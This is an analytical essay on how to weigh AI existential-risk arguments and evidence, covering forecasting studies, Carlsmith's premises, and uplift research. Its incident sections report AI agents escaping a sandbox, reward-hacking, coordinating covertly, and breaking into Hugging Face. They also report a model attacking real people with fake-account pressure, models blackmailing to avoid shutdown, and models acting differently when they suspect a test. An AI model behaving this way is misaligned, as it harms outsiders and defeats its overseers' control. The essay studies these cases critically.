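The other four clashes, including the one between turbojets and perpetual motion, supposedly follow from the forecast about gradual progress. This is better than trading analogies because researchers can run experiments, such as pitting defending AI systems against attacking ones on a simulated network to see which win.

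Some of the models' answers are questionable, though. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether the history of countermeasures is a guide to a new kind of disaster, not about the history itself. Their dispute looks more like one over a causal belief than over a present fact. Someone could also accept that progress will be gradual and still deny that any guardrail will last forever, so settling the forecast might resolve less of the argument than the models' answers imply.

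The larger difficulty is that the two conclusions may not conflict. LeCun thinks people can manage the risk, and Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee safety forever. Both are true of commercial aviation. If both are also true of AI, the important question is how much risk remains, and neither conclusion includes an estimate of it.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether opponents who do give figures would converge if they argued carefully for long enough. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 22 participants, split evenly between skeptics and people concerned about the risk. The skeptics were nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events,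 and two subject experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well.

The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, debating online and meeting in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which people live on comfortably but machines make the decisions.

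The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The arguments had less effect than even this small convergence suggests, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The skeptics' average estimate moved further from the concerned group's, falling from 0.54% to 0.46%.

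Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. In a survey at the end, each side listed the best arguments for the other side's view, and these lists largely matched the arguments the other side gave for itself. Rosenberg and colleagues concede, though, that people can summarize an argument without appreciating its strength.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on 33, nearly all due to resolve by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

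Beyond that question, the two sides wanted different evidence. The concerned group would learn most from progress or failure in alignment research, while the skeptics would learn most from new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully. Near-term economic growth and many of the usual AI capability milestones come up often in public arguments, but they mattered little to either side.

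Part of the reason is arithmetic. For any possible finding,

P(catastrophe) = P(finding) × P(catastrophe, if finding) + P(no finding) × P(catastrophe, if no finding)

Suppose a skeptic's overall estimate is 0.1% and some finding would raise it to 1%. The skeptic can give that finding at most a 10% chance, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Even an open-minded forecaster with a very low estimate must therefore expect most evidence to change it very little.

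The groups disagreed more about the long run. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm, such as halving the population, within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave a similar 30%, so much of the dispute was about whether such harm would happen by 2100.

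As in the podcast results, values weren't the main source of disagreement. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But the groups started from different worldviews. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. The skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments in general. This disagreement about what should count as evidence doesn't fit well into any of the five types of premise, a gap that Koçak and colleagues acknowledge in their scheme.

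Twenty-two people can't represent everyone who has thought about AI, and the organizers picked them because they disagreed. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, paid for the project, and its staff suggested some of the concerned participants. The estimates date from spring 2023, so they don't show how either group would judge today's AI. Weak convergence also occurs on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

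The answers to most of the 2030 questions will eventually show which group made better short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how much to trust that group's forecasts for 2100.

### Multiplying the steps

A well-known version of the argument that skeptics distrust for its length assigns a probability to each step. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. The last column shows the probabilities of an invented reader who is somewhat more worried than Carlsmith at almost every step.

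| Premise | Carlsmith | More worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They will have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 60% |
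| 4. Some systems in use will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 80% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 60% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | about 5% | about 20% |

The worried reader's estimate for each step is within 20 percentage points of Carlsmith's, but their overall risk estimate is nearly four times as high. Two people can argue for a long time about whether the risk is 5% or 20% without discovering that neither finds the other's estimate for any individual step unreasonable.

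Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubting the argument. Narrow, specialized systems might do most of what people want from AI, which would weaken the second premise. Testing might reveal most of the dangerous systems before anyone uses them, and smaller accidents might prompt a response before one causes a trillion dollars of damage. Even that much damage would be only about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, which is far short of ending human power.

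He also tells readers not to rely on the total. With his own low and high values for each premise, the total ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%.

The table is more useful for finding a disagreement than for forecasting. Carlsmith chose 65% for the first premise before ChatGPT existed, and many people would now go higher. But even if you are certain of the first two premises, his other numbers give an overall risk of only about 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 50% must also be far more pessimistic than he is about the third, fourth and fifth premises, giving each roughly 80%. Those are the premises to ask about, and further evidence that AI is improving quickly doesn't directly support any of them.

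### Too many steps, or too few

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that splitting a claim into many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican nominee in 2016. After Trump passed four, Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of success, while prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky thinks Silver failed to imagine the later stages properly, because a Trump who had passed the first four would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind at the start.

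People are also reluctant to give high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, which describes the same objection, breaks the market's figure into something like an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Many careful people would have found those numbers overconfident. But someone who never gives any step more than 80% will give a six-step argument at most 26% and a ten-step argument at most 11%, however strong each step is.

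A third problem is that the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. For example, an AI that doesn't meet Carlsmith's first definition might still seize power. He accepts this, treats his total as a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind, and would add a percentage point or two.

Multiplication is still the right method if a conclusion requires six things, because its probability is the product of the six conditional probabilities. Guessing the total directly only hides the steps. Carlsmith checked his estimate by compressing the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, as he partly admits, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

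*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing separate routes to disaster can produce the opposite error. Ten independent routes with a modest-sounding 10% chance each would give a 65% chance that at least one of them happens. When a warning rests on many routes, or a dismissal on many hurdles, it helps to redo the estimate with fewer. If the answer changes a lot, it depended more on how someone divided the argument than on evidence.

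### Assumptions inside the steps

A single premise can contain several claims. Carlsmith's first premise combines a date, a level of ability, a capacity to plan and an understanding of power, so a reader may accept that AI will reach that level of ability but doubt that it will happen by that date. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats several of these parts separately, including whether an AI would know that it is an AI and whether it would know if it is still in training.

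The third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want some of the same things, such as resources and not being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this idea and that its leading defenses don't establish one. There is a large gap between "power is useful for many goals" and "AI systems will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity". If the criticism is right, both premises deserve lower probabilities than someone who assumed the strong version would give them. They still deserve more than zero, because the strong version could be true even if no one has defended it well yet.

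*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) looks for unstated assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, found by a database search in September 2024. Many of the papers treat humans and machines as rivals in a contest, an image that goes back to Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a person and to games between people and computers. Beating someone at a game doesn't show that a system wants anything, so an argument that moves from winning contests to seizing control needs another premise.

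Many of the papers tied loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or a similar inner state. One divides the future into periods before and after machines acquire self-consciousness, and another assumes that an AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. These are large claims with little support. Bareis and colleagues also object to assumptions of accelerating growth and to speculative calculations of tipping points.

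These criticisms weaken the papers that make the assumptions, but they don't refute arguments that avoid them. Carlsmith's argument, for example, requires systems that can plan and model the world accurately, but it doesn't require them to feel anything. Bareis and colleagues also reviewed only peer-reviewed work, which excluded most of the blogs, books and reports where, as they acknowledge, much of this debate takes place.

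They also object that few of the papers discuss infrastructure, politics or the power of the companies that own the systems, and this objection is harder to answer. Any AI that took control would need electricity, chips and repairs, which people now provide and could withhold. This dependence matters for Carlsmith's fifth premise, the step from a trillion dollars of damage to permanent disempowerment. Anyone who assigns that premise a probability should be able to explain how the AI would keep those supplies or do without them, if the probability is high, or why people would notice in time and agree to cut them off, if it is low.

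## What incidents and laboratory tests can show

The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project expected to learn a lot from demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully. By the autumn of 2026 there were dozens of reported cases of AI misbehavior, some in laboratories and some on real companies' servers. People drew opposite conclusions from the same cases.

Six questions help with any such report:

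- **Did it happen outside a test?** Misbehavior in an invented scenario shows what a model can do. Misbehavior in ordinary use also shows that ordinary conditions can bring it out.
- **How often did it happen, and out of how many attempts?**
- **What instructions did the system have?** If someone told a model to win at any cost, its ruthlessness is partly obedience.
- **What else would explain it?** Common candidates are a broken task, a misunderstanding, or a habit that training rewarded.
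- **Who could check?** A company's account of its own model is weaker evidence than records that outsiders have examined.
- **How far is it from the conclusion?** A model that cheats on a test is a long way from one that takes over a country.

Many headlines are less alarming once you ask the second question. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some faked results or tried to cover their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The survey is good evidence that the problem isn't confined to one company, but a count of incidents doesn't show how often agents act this way.

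### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. The agents ran in an environment designed to keep them off the open internet, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the attack ended.

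Nobody seriously disputes this much. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI had contacted it, and OpenAI had little to gain by admitting what happened. OpenAI's report also lists warnings the company missed. Agents had been leaving each other unauthorized messages since May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, two days after discovering that agents had taken control of one of its internal services.

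Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, wrote the fullest account of the agents' behavior, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had set up a shared message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

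The trouble began with an unintended flaw in the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken in the way the task requires. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. In much of what they did afterwards, including the attack on Hugging Face, they were trying to learn how to get past this check. OpenAI had never installed it, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and received full marks.

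The agents' instructions did not permit the attack. OpenAI had told them to use only one specified weakness and said that any other approach would fail. In their written reasoning, many acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and the investigators found none that mistook the attack for part of the assignment. One gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". A few showed some restraint. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger to ask for access, although it had found the credentials that started the break-in. Wijk and colleagues searched their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

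It is harder to say how often agents behave like this. The 700 attackers were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents, but more than 90% of the agents already established on the message board when the attack took off joined in. Neither figure is the chance that a single agent would do this alone, because the agents were reading each other's messages and copying each other's plans. For the same reason, the 700 attackers are closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones. About 95% of them ran on a single research model that OpenAI never meant to release, with its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI reports that it had trained this model while earlier agents were already using an improvised message board, so the model may have picked up the habit then.

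### What METR could not check

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between June 26 and July 13. Almost all the evidence dates from the last week of that period. The agreement excluded the questions that matter most to anyone using the incident to predict a catastrophe: whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior.

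The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. They couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers, so they couldn't test whether changing the conditions changed the behavior. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that treating a company harshly would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected how they drafted the report, though they stand by its findings.

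The team had far too much material to read, so it gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to accept the attackers' account of their own actions. Hjalmar Wijk described it as "very credulous" in The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

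Some readers on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that nobody should call such an inquiry independent. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back and supplied more data when the first batch proved inadequate. The messages exist, and the team matched well over 95% of a random sample to agents whose transcripts it held. The findings about motive are less certain. An AI classifier judged that 97 of 100 agents had joined the attack at least partly to learn about the scorer, but the team had no time to inspect the classifier's work closely. By comparison, Anthropic offered METR eight weeks, with the option of an extension, to investigate break-ins by Anthropic's models.

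### "Exactly what has been predicted"

Many people who were already worried felt vindicated. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz called the incident "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than he had thought possible. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Cotra's figure conveys alarm but is hard to check, because nobody knows how far away a takeover is or how to measure the distance.

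OpenAI's report attributes the incident to reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, made worse by training that encourages models to persist. The company argues that the monitoring on its public products would have caught the attack. In *An AI Security Facepalm*, analysts at the research firm Forrester blamed people at OpenAI for trusting the company's barriers while running models it had pushed to defeat obstacles. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI offers straight-laced postmortem* that OpenAI is wrong to regard the problem as "mostly prosaic."

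These explanations conflict less than they seem to. Reward hacking may well explain the agents' misbehavior, but that doesn't make it harmless, since instrumental convergence is supposed to apply to systems with ordinary goals too. While working toward a passing score, these agents collected passwords, internet access and several hundred collaborators, which supports the modest version of instrumental convergence.

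The incident is much weaker evidence for the further step of disempowering humanity. None of the agents needed control of anything beyond the test, and when Hugging Face cut off their access, some of those still running noted this and waited. But agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's systems after July 13, and METR's team was not allowed to examine that episode. Nobody outside the company knows how those agents would have responded to an attempt to stop them.

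### Did the model think its target was real?

A second case from the same month shows how researchers can test an innocent explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models and had left internet access on. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that in 10 runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 10 came from Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but no harm resulted.

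The model may have innocently believed that its targets weren't real. It was taking part in an exercise on a simulated network, and in its written reasoning it often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated too. Anthropic had explained some earlier break-ins this way, saying that its prompts had wrongly told Claude there was no internet access, so Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. A LessWrong post, *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, objected that this explanation trusts the model's stated beliefs too much, because a model may reason its way to whatever belief lets it continue. In August, UK AISI couldn't say which explanation was true of Mythos 5 and described its evidence as "a mixed picture".

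The institute then ran an experiment, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers recreated the exercise in a simulation and gave the model a standard summary of everything it had done so far. In some runs they let it continue, and in others they stopped and asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. They also edited the summary to say, more and more clearly, that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If an honest mistake had caused the attacks, this information should have reduced them.

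The attack rate stayed the same, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When the researchers asked, the model frequently said that an attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in the same situation. It also often gave bad reasons for thinking that a target was simulated but never for thinking that one was real, whereas a model that was merely confused would make both kinds of mistake.

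The replays were simulations, however, so a model that doubted the edited summary would have been right. A tester can write "this person is real" into a fictional scenario. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that Mythos 5 believed it was attacking a human being, but it does show that telling the model the truth is not an adequate safeguard. It also makes the honest-mistake explanation much less plausible than it was in August.

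Anthropic also replayed the original run from one point with different models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. The setup was the same for all four, so much of the difference must come from the models. This weakens the claim that the setup would have provoked any model. Still, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but milder problems in models from other companies.

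### Blackmail at an invented company

Before 2026 the best-known evidence of this kind came from *Agentic Misalignment*, a laboratory study published in June 2025 by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger. The study tested 16 models from several developers. Each model ran a fictional company's email system and had a harmless business goal. In the main scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model could let the shutdown go ahead, argue against it or threaten to reveal the affair.

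Most of the models often chose blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did it in 96% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Directly telling the models not to do such things reduced the rate but didn't eliminate it.

Those percentages come from one deliberately designed scenario. The researchers had closed off the model's other ways of protecting its goal and placed the secret and the threat close together among a handful of emails. They acknowledged this and said they knew of no such behavior in real use. The 96% figure therefore measures how often the model resorted to blackmail when it had a motive, the means and few alternatives, not how likely an office assistant is to blackmail someone.

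A month later, twelve researchers at UK AISI published a critique of the whole line of research, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). It compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and delighted researchers by signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after these findings.

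Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in AI research. They argue that researchers rely on striking anecdotes, lack proper control conditions, rarely state what would count as scheming, and describe models in terms of human motives. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told a model that "nothing else matters" except its goal, then reported that it would disable oversight to achieve that goal. The researchers first needed to rule out the possibility that the model was simply following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues ask for better experiments because they think the danger deserves to be taken seriously.

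The criticism is sound, but it doesn't invalidate the blackmail study. Lynch and colleagues did run comparisons. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the misbehavior nearly vanished, which suggests that the models were responding to those pressures rather than blackmailing at random. A contrived test can also answer a limited question well. Crash tests are artificial, but they still show which cars crumple in a collision. They don't show how often people crash, and much of the coverage of the blackmail study made the mistake of treating it as evidence of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use.

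Anthropic describes a later case from ordinary use, in which a volunteer maintaining a popular programming library rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to coerce him into changing his mind. This is close to the danger described in the blackmail study, but it is only one case. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported new simulations with models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Anthropic says the results show what turns up when researchers actively look for misbehavior, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens in everyday use either.

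Incidents also need to be described in plain language. Accounts of the Hugging Face incident describe agents that "sacrificed" themselves for the swarm, which makes their behavior sound heroic. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, in order to gather information for others. That behavior is odd and important, but many of those agents had little to lose, because they had concluded that their tasks were impossible or that the scorer would disqualify them.

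### When a model suspects a test

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Summerfield and colleagues describe one study in which models did this well when asked to judge whether a conversation they had read was a test. This ability weakens both alarming and reassuring results. A model that recognizes a scenario as fiction may be acting out the villain's role that the story seems to call for, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

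In the blackmail study, Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real before acting. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the trials where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. If that pattern is general, tests make models look safer than they are. But in the UK incident, Mythos 5 did the reverse and used the idea that it was in a simulation to justify attacking. You can't correct for a model's suspicion by adding a fixed amount to the estimated danger, because the suspicion may make it behave better or worse.

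Newer Claude models attacked less often in replays of the UK exercise. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realized they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both could be partly right. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because otherwise evaluators would have to discount bad behavior whenever a model wrote that its situation wasn't real.

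One remedy is to make tests harder to recognize. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried this by simulating a coding assistant at work inside an AI company. Another remedy is to keep monitoring the model after testing ends. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, a 24-hour alignment review before deploying it more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behavior appeared only later, during monitored use by staff. A clean result before release is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave over months of work on real systems.

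### What an international panel concluded

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is the nearest thing to a consensus judgment on these risks. More than 100 experts wrote it, with Yoshua Bengio as chair and over 30 countries backing it. They defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision, and noted that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. They also warned that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities.

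The panel made its judgment five months before the Hugging Face attack began. Since then, agents have worked together for days without permission, broken into at least one well-defended company, and gone unnoticed by their own developer for a week. These events are evidence of the abilities the panel thought were improving, and they leave less reason to feel reassured than there was in February.

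None of this was loss of control as the panel defines it. Hugging Face shut the intruders out, and OpenAI contained its agents and locked away the main model. The agents depended throughout on computers that people owned and could turn off. To refute the February judgment, a critic would need a case in which people knew about a rogue system, tried to stop it and couldn't. A company could restore the confidence of February only by showing that its monitors now catch this kind of activity as it happens.

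### How far to change your mind

Evidence should change your mind to the extent that it is more likely if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule makes this exact. It is simplest in odds, where a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence, if the worry is right) ÷ P(evidence, if the worry is wrong)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. Estimating it requires a precisely stated worry, such as "AI will permanently escape human control by 2050". If an incident is three times as likely when this worry is right as when it is wrong, the ratio is 3. A skeptic who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which become 3 to 99, or about 3%. Someone who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which become 3 to 4, or about 43%.

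Both have reasoned correctly from the same event, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from 19 percentage points to 40. This is one reason the events of summer 2026 didn't settle the argument. A skeptic who is unconcerned by an incident and someone who is horrified by it may still agree completely about how strong the evidence is.

The six questions are mostly ways of estimating the ratio. The figures in this table are invented, but they show how much the answers matter:

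| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident three times likelier if the worry is right | 3 | 3% | 43% |
| The same incident, if a faulty test would probably have caused it anyway | 1.2 | 1.2% | 23% |
| Two independent incidents with a ratio of 3 each | 9 | 8% | 69% |
| Good behavior from a model that can recognize tests | 0.95 | 0.95% | 19% |

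In the second row, impossible tasks and missing safeguards make the incident quite likely even in a world where AI stays under control, so it is weak evidence about which world we are in. That is the best argument for taking the Hugging Face attack calmly. The strongest counterargument is that a faulty test doesn't fully explain why the agents went ahead with an attack they had identified as out of bounds. People who disagree about the incident can make progress by each writing down the two probabilities in the fraction. A clean test result can be nearly worthless as evidence, as the last row shows. If a dangerous model would have passed 90% of the time and a safe one 95%, passing barely distinguishes them.

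The third row applies only if the incidents are independent, and the two from July 2026 weren't. Both arose in hacking exercises with safeguards off and an available route to the internet, so whatever made the first likely also made the second likely. Multiplying by three twice would count those shared conditions as evidence about AI. The agent that attacked a software maintainer during ordinary use did less damage than the swarm at Hugging Face, but it may be worth counting separately because the attack didn't arise from a hacking exercise.

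## Measuring added danger: AI and biological attacks

Researchers can't rerun the Hugging Face attack without AI to see what would have happened, but they can make roughly that comparison for another common warning, that AI will help someone carry out a biological attack. They give one group an AI model and a similar group only the internet, assign both the same task, and compare how far they get. The difference measures uplift, which is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task above what other tools allow.

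Expert testimony is hard to weigh without that comparison. In April 2026 David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had tested a chatbot for its maker, said it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask, with a "deviousness and cunning" he found chilling. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. Relman's account could be accurate even if the chatbot's answers came from public information. He knows what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so his experience doesn't show how much an untrained person would gain, or how much of that they could have found with a search engine.

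### Added risk in six parts

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this comparison into a checklist. Sayash Kapoor is also one of the two authors of the "normal technology" essay. The checklist was for open models, which anyone can download and modify and which the developer can't recall. They argue that what matters is marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists, such as web search or closed models. An assessment needs six parts:

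| Part | What to ask about biological attacks |
|---|---|
| Threat | Who would attack, how, and with what resources? A lone novice and a state laboratory need different help. |
| Existing risk | How likely are attacks without the model? |
| Existing defenses | What already stops them, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA? |
| Evidence of added risk | How much further do people get with the model than without it? |
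| Ease of defense | Could new safeguards cancel out the increase? |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What does the conclusion take for granted, for example about future models? |

The existing risk is low, judging by past attacks. The Global Terrorism Database lists 36 biological attacks over 50 years, out of almost 210,000 attacks of all kinds, and at least half of the 36 killed no one. This record is a poor guide to the worst case, because one contagious agent could kill more people than all 36 attacks combined.

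Kapoor and colleagues applied the checklist to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The one on biological weapons offered no evidence of added risk. An incomplete study can still be correct, they note, but it doesn't show by itself that the model adds danger. With the same checklist, they judged the added risk from open models low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

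### Where the early citations led

In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn checked how well policy writers had supported the claim about biology by following every citation related to biological weapons in one paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly.

According to the essay, good evidence must show that the model supplies information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that the lack of that information is a real obstacle. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for instance, is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

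Few of the policy paper's citations came close to measuring the added danger. The paper offered GPT-4's ability to re-engineer harmful compounds as evidence, but OpenAI's own document described compounds that were "publicly available online". Another cited paper called it an open question whether chatbots teach such subjects better than search engines do. The best support came from Anthropic, whose experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than the internet alone would, and that the effect was "likely small today" but growing fast. It published no data, so outsiders could not check this conclusion. The remaining citations all led back to a single experiment, a classroom exercise with chatbots that had no internet-only group.

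Defenders of the policy paper replied that it explicitly avoided claiming that existing models were too risky. Some added that biosecurity researchers hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that if people want laws based on secret evidence, the reasoning they do make public must be above reproach. A second team, whose paper the essay also criticized, conceded that without a control group that used only the internet, their experiment didn't show that current open models raise the risk. They stood by their main point, which was about future models.

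1a3orn also accused Open Philanthropy, which had funded most of the criticized work, of paying for research that would always reach the same conclusion. In the forum discussion *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, one commenter thought this charge mattered more than the critique of the evidence. It is also harder to establish, because propagandists would produce weak citations, but so would honest people who feared future models and cited whatever existed. The criticism of the evidence holds up regardless of motives, though it shows only a lack of proof in 2023, which doesn't mean there was no danger.

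### The first controlled studies

In early 2024, the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published a study in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a chatbot as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023 and had their usual safeguards on.

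OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave the biologists who used AI a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. The OpenAI and RAND studies both graded written answers and plans, so they couldn't show whether anyone could carry out a plan. RAND's study, with only 15 teams, was also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect.

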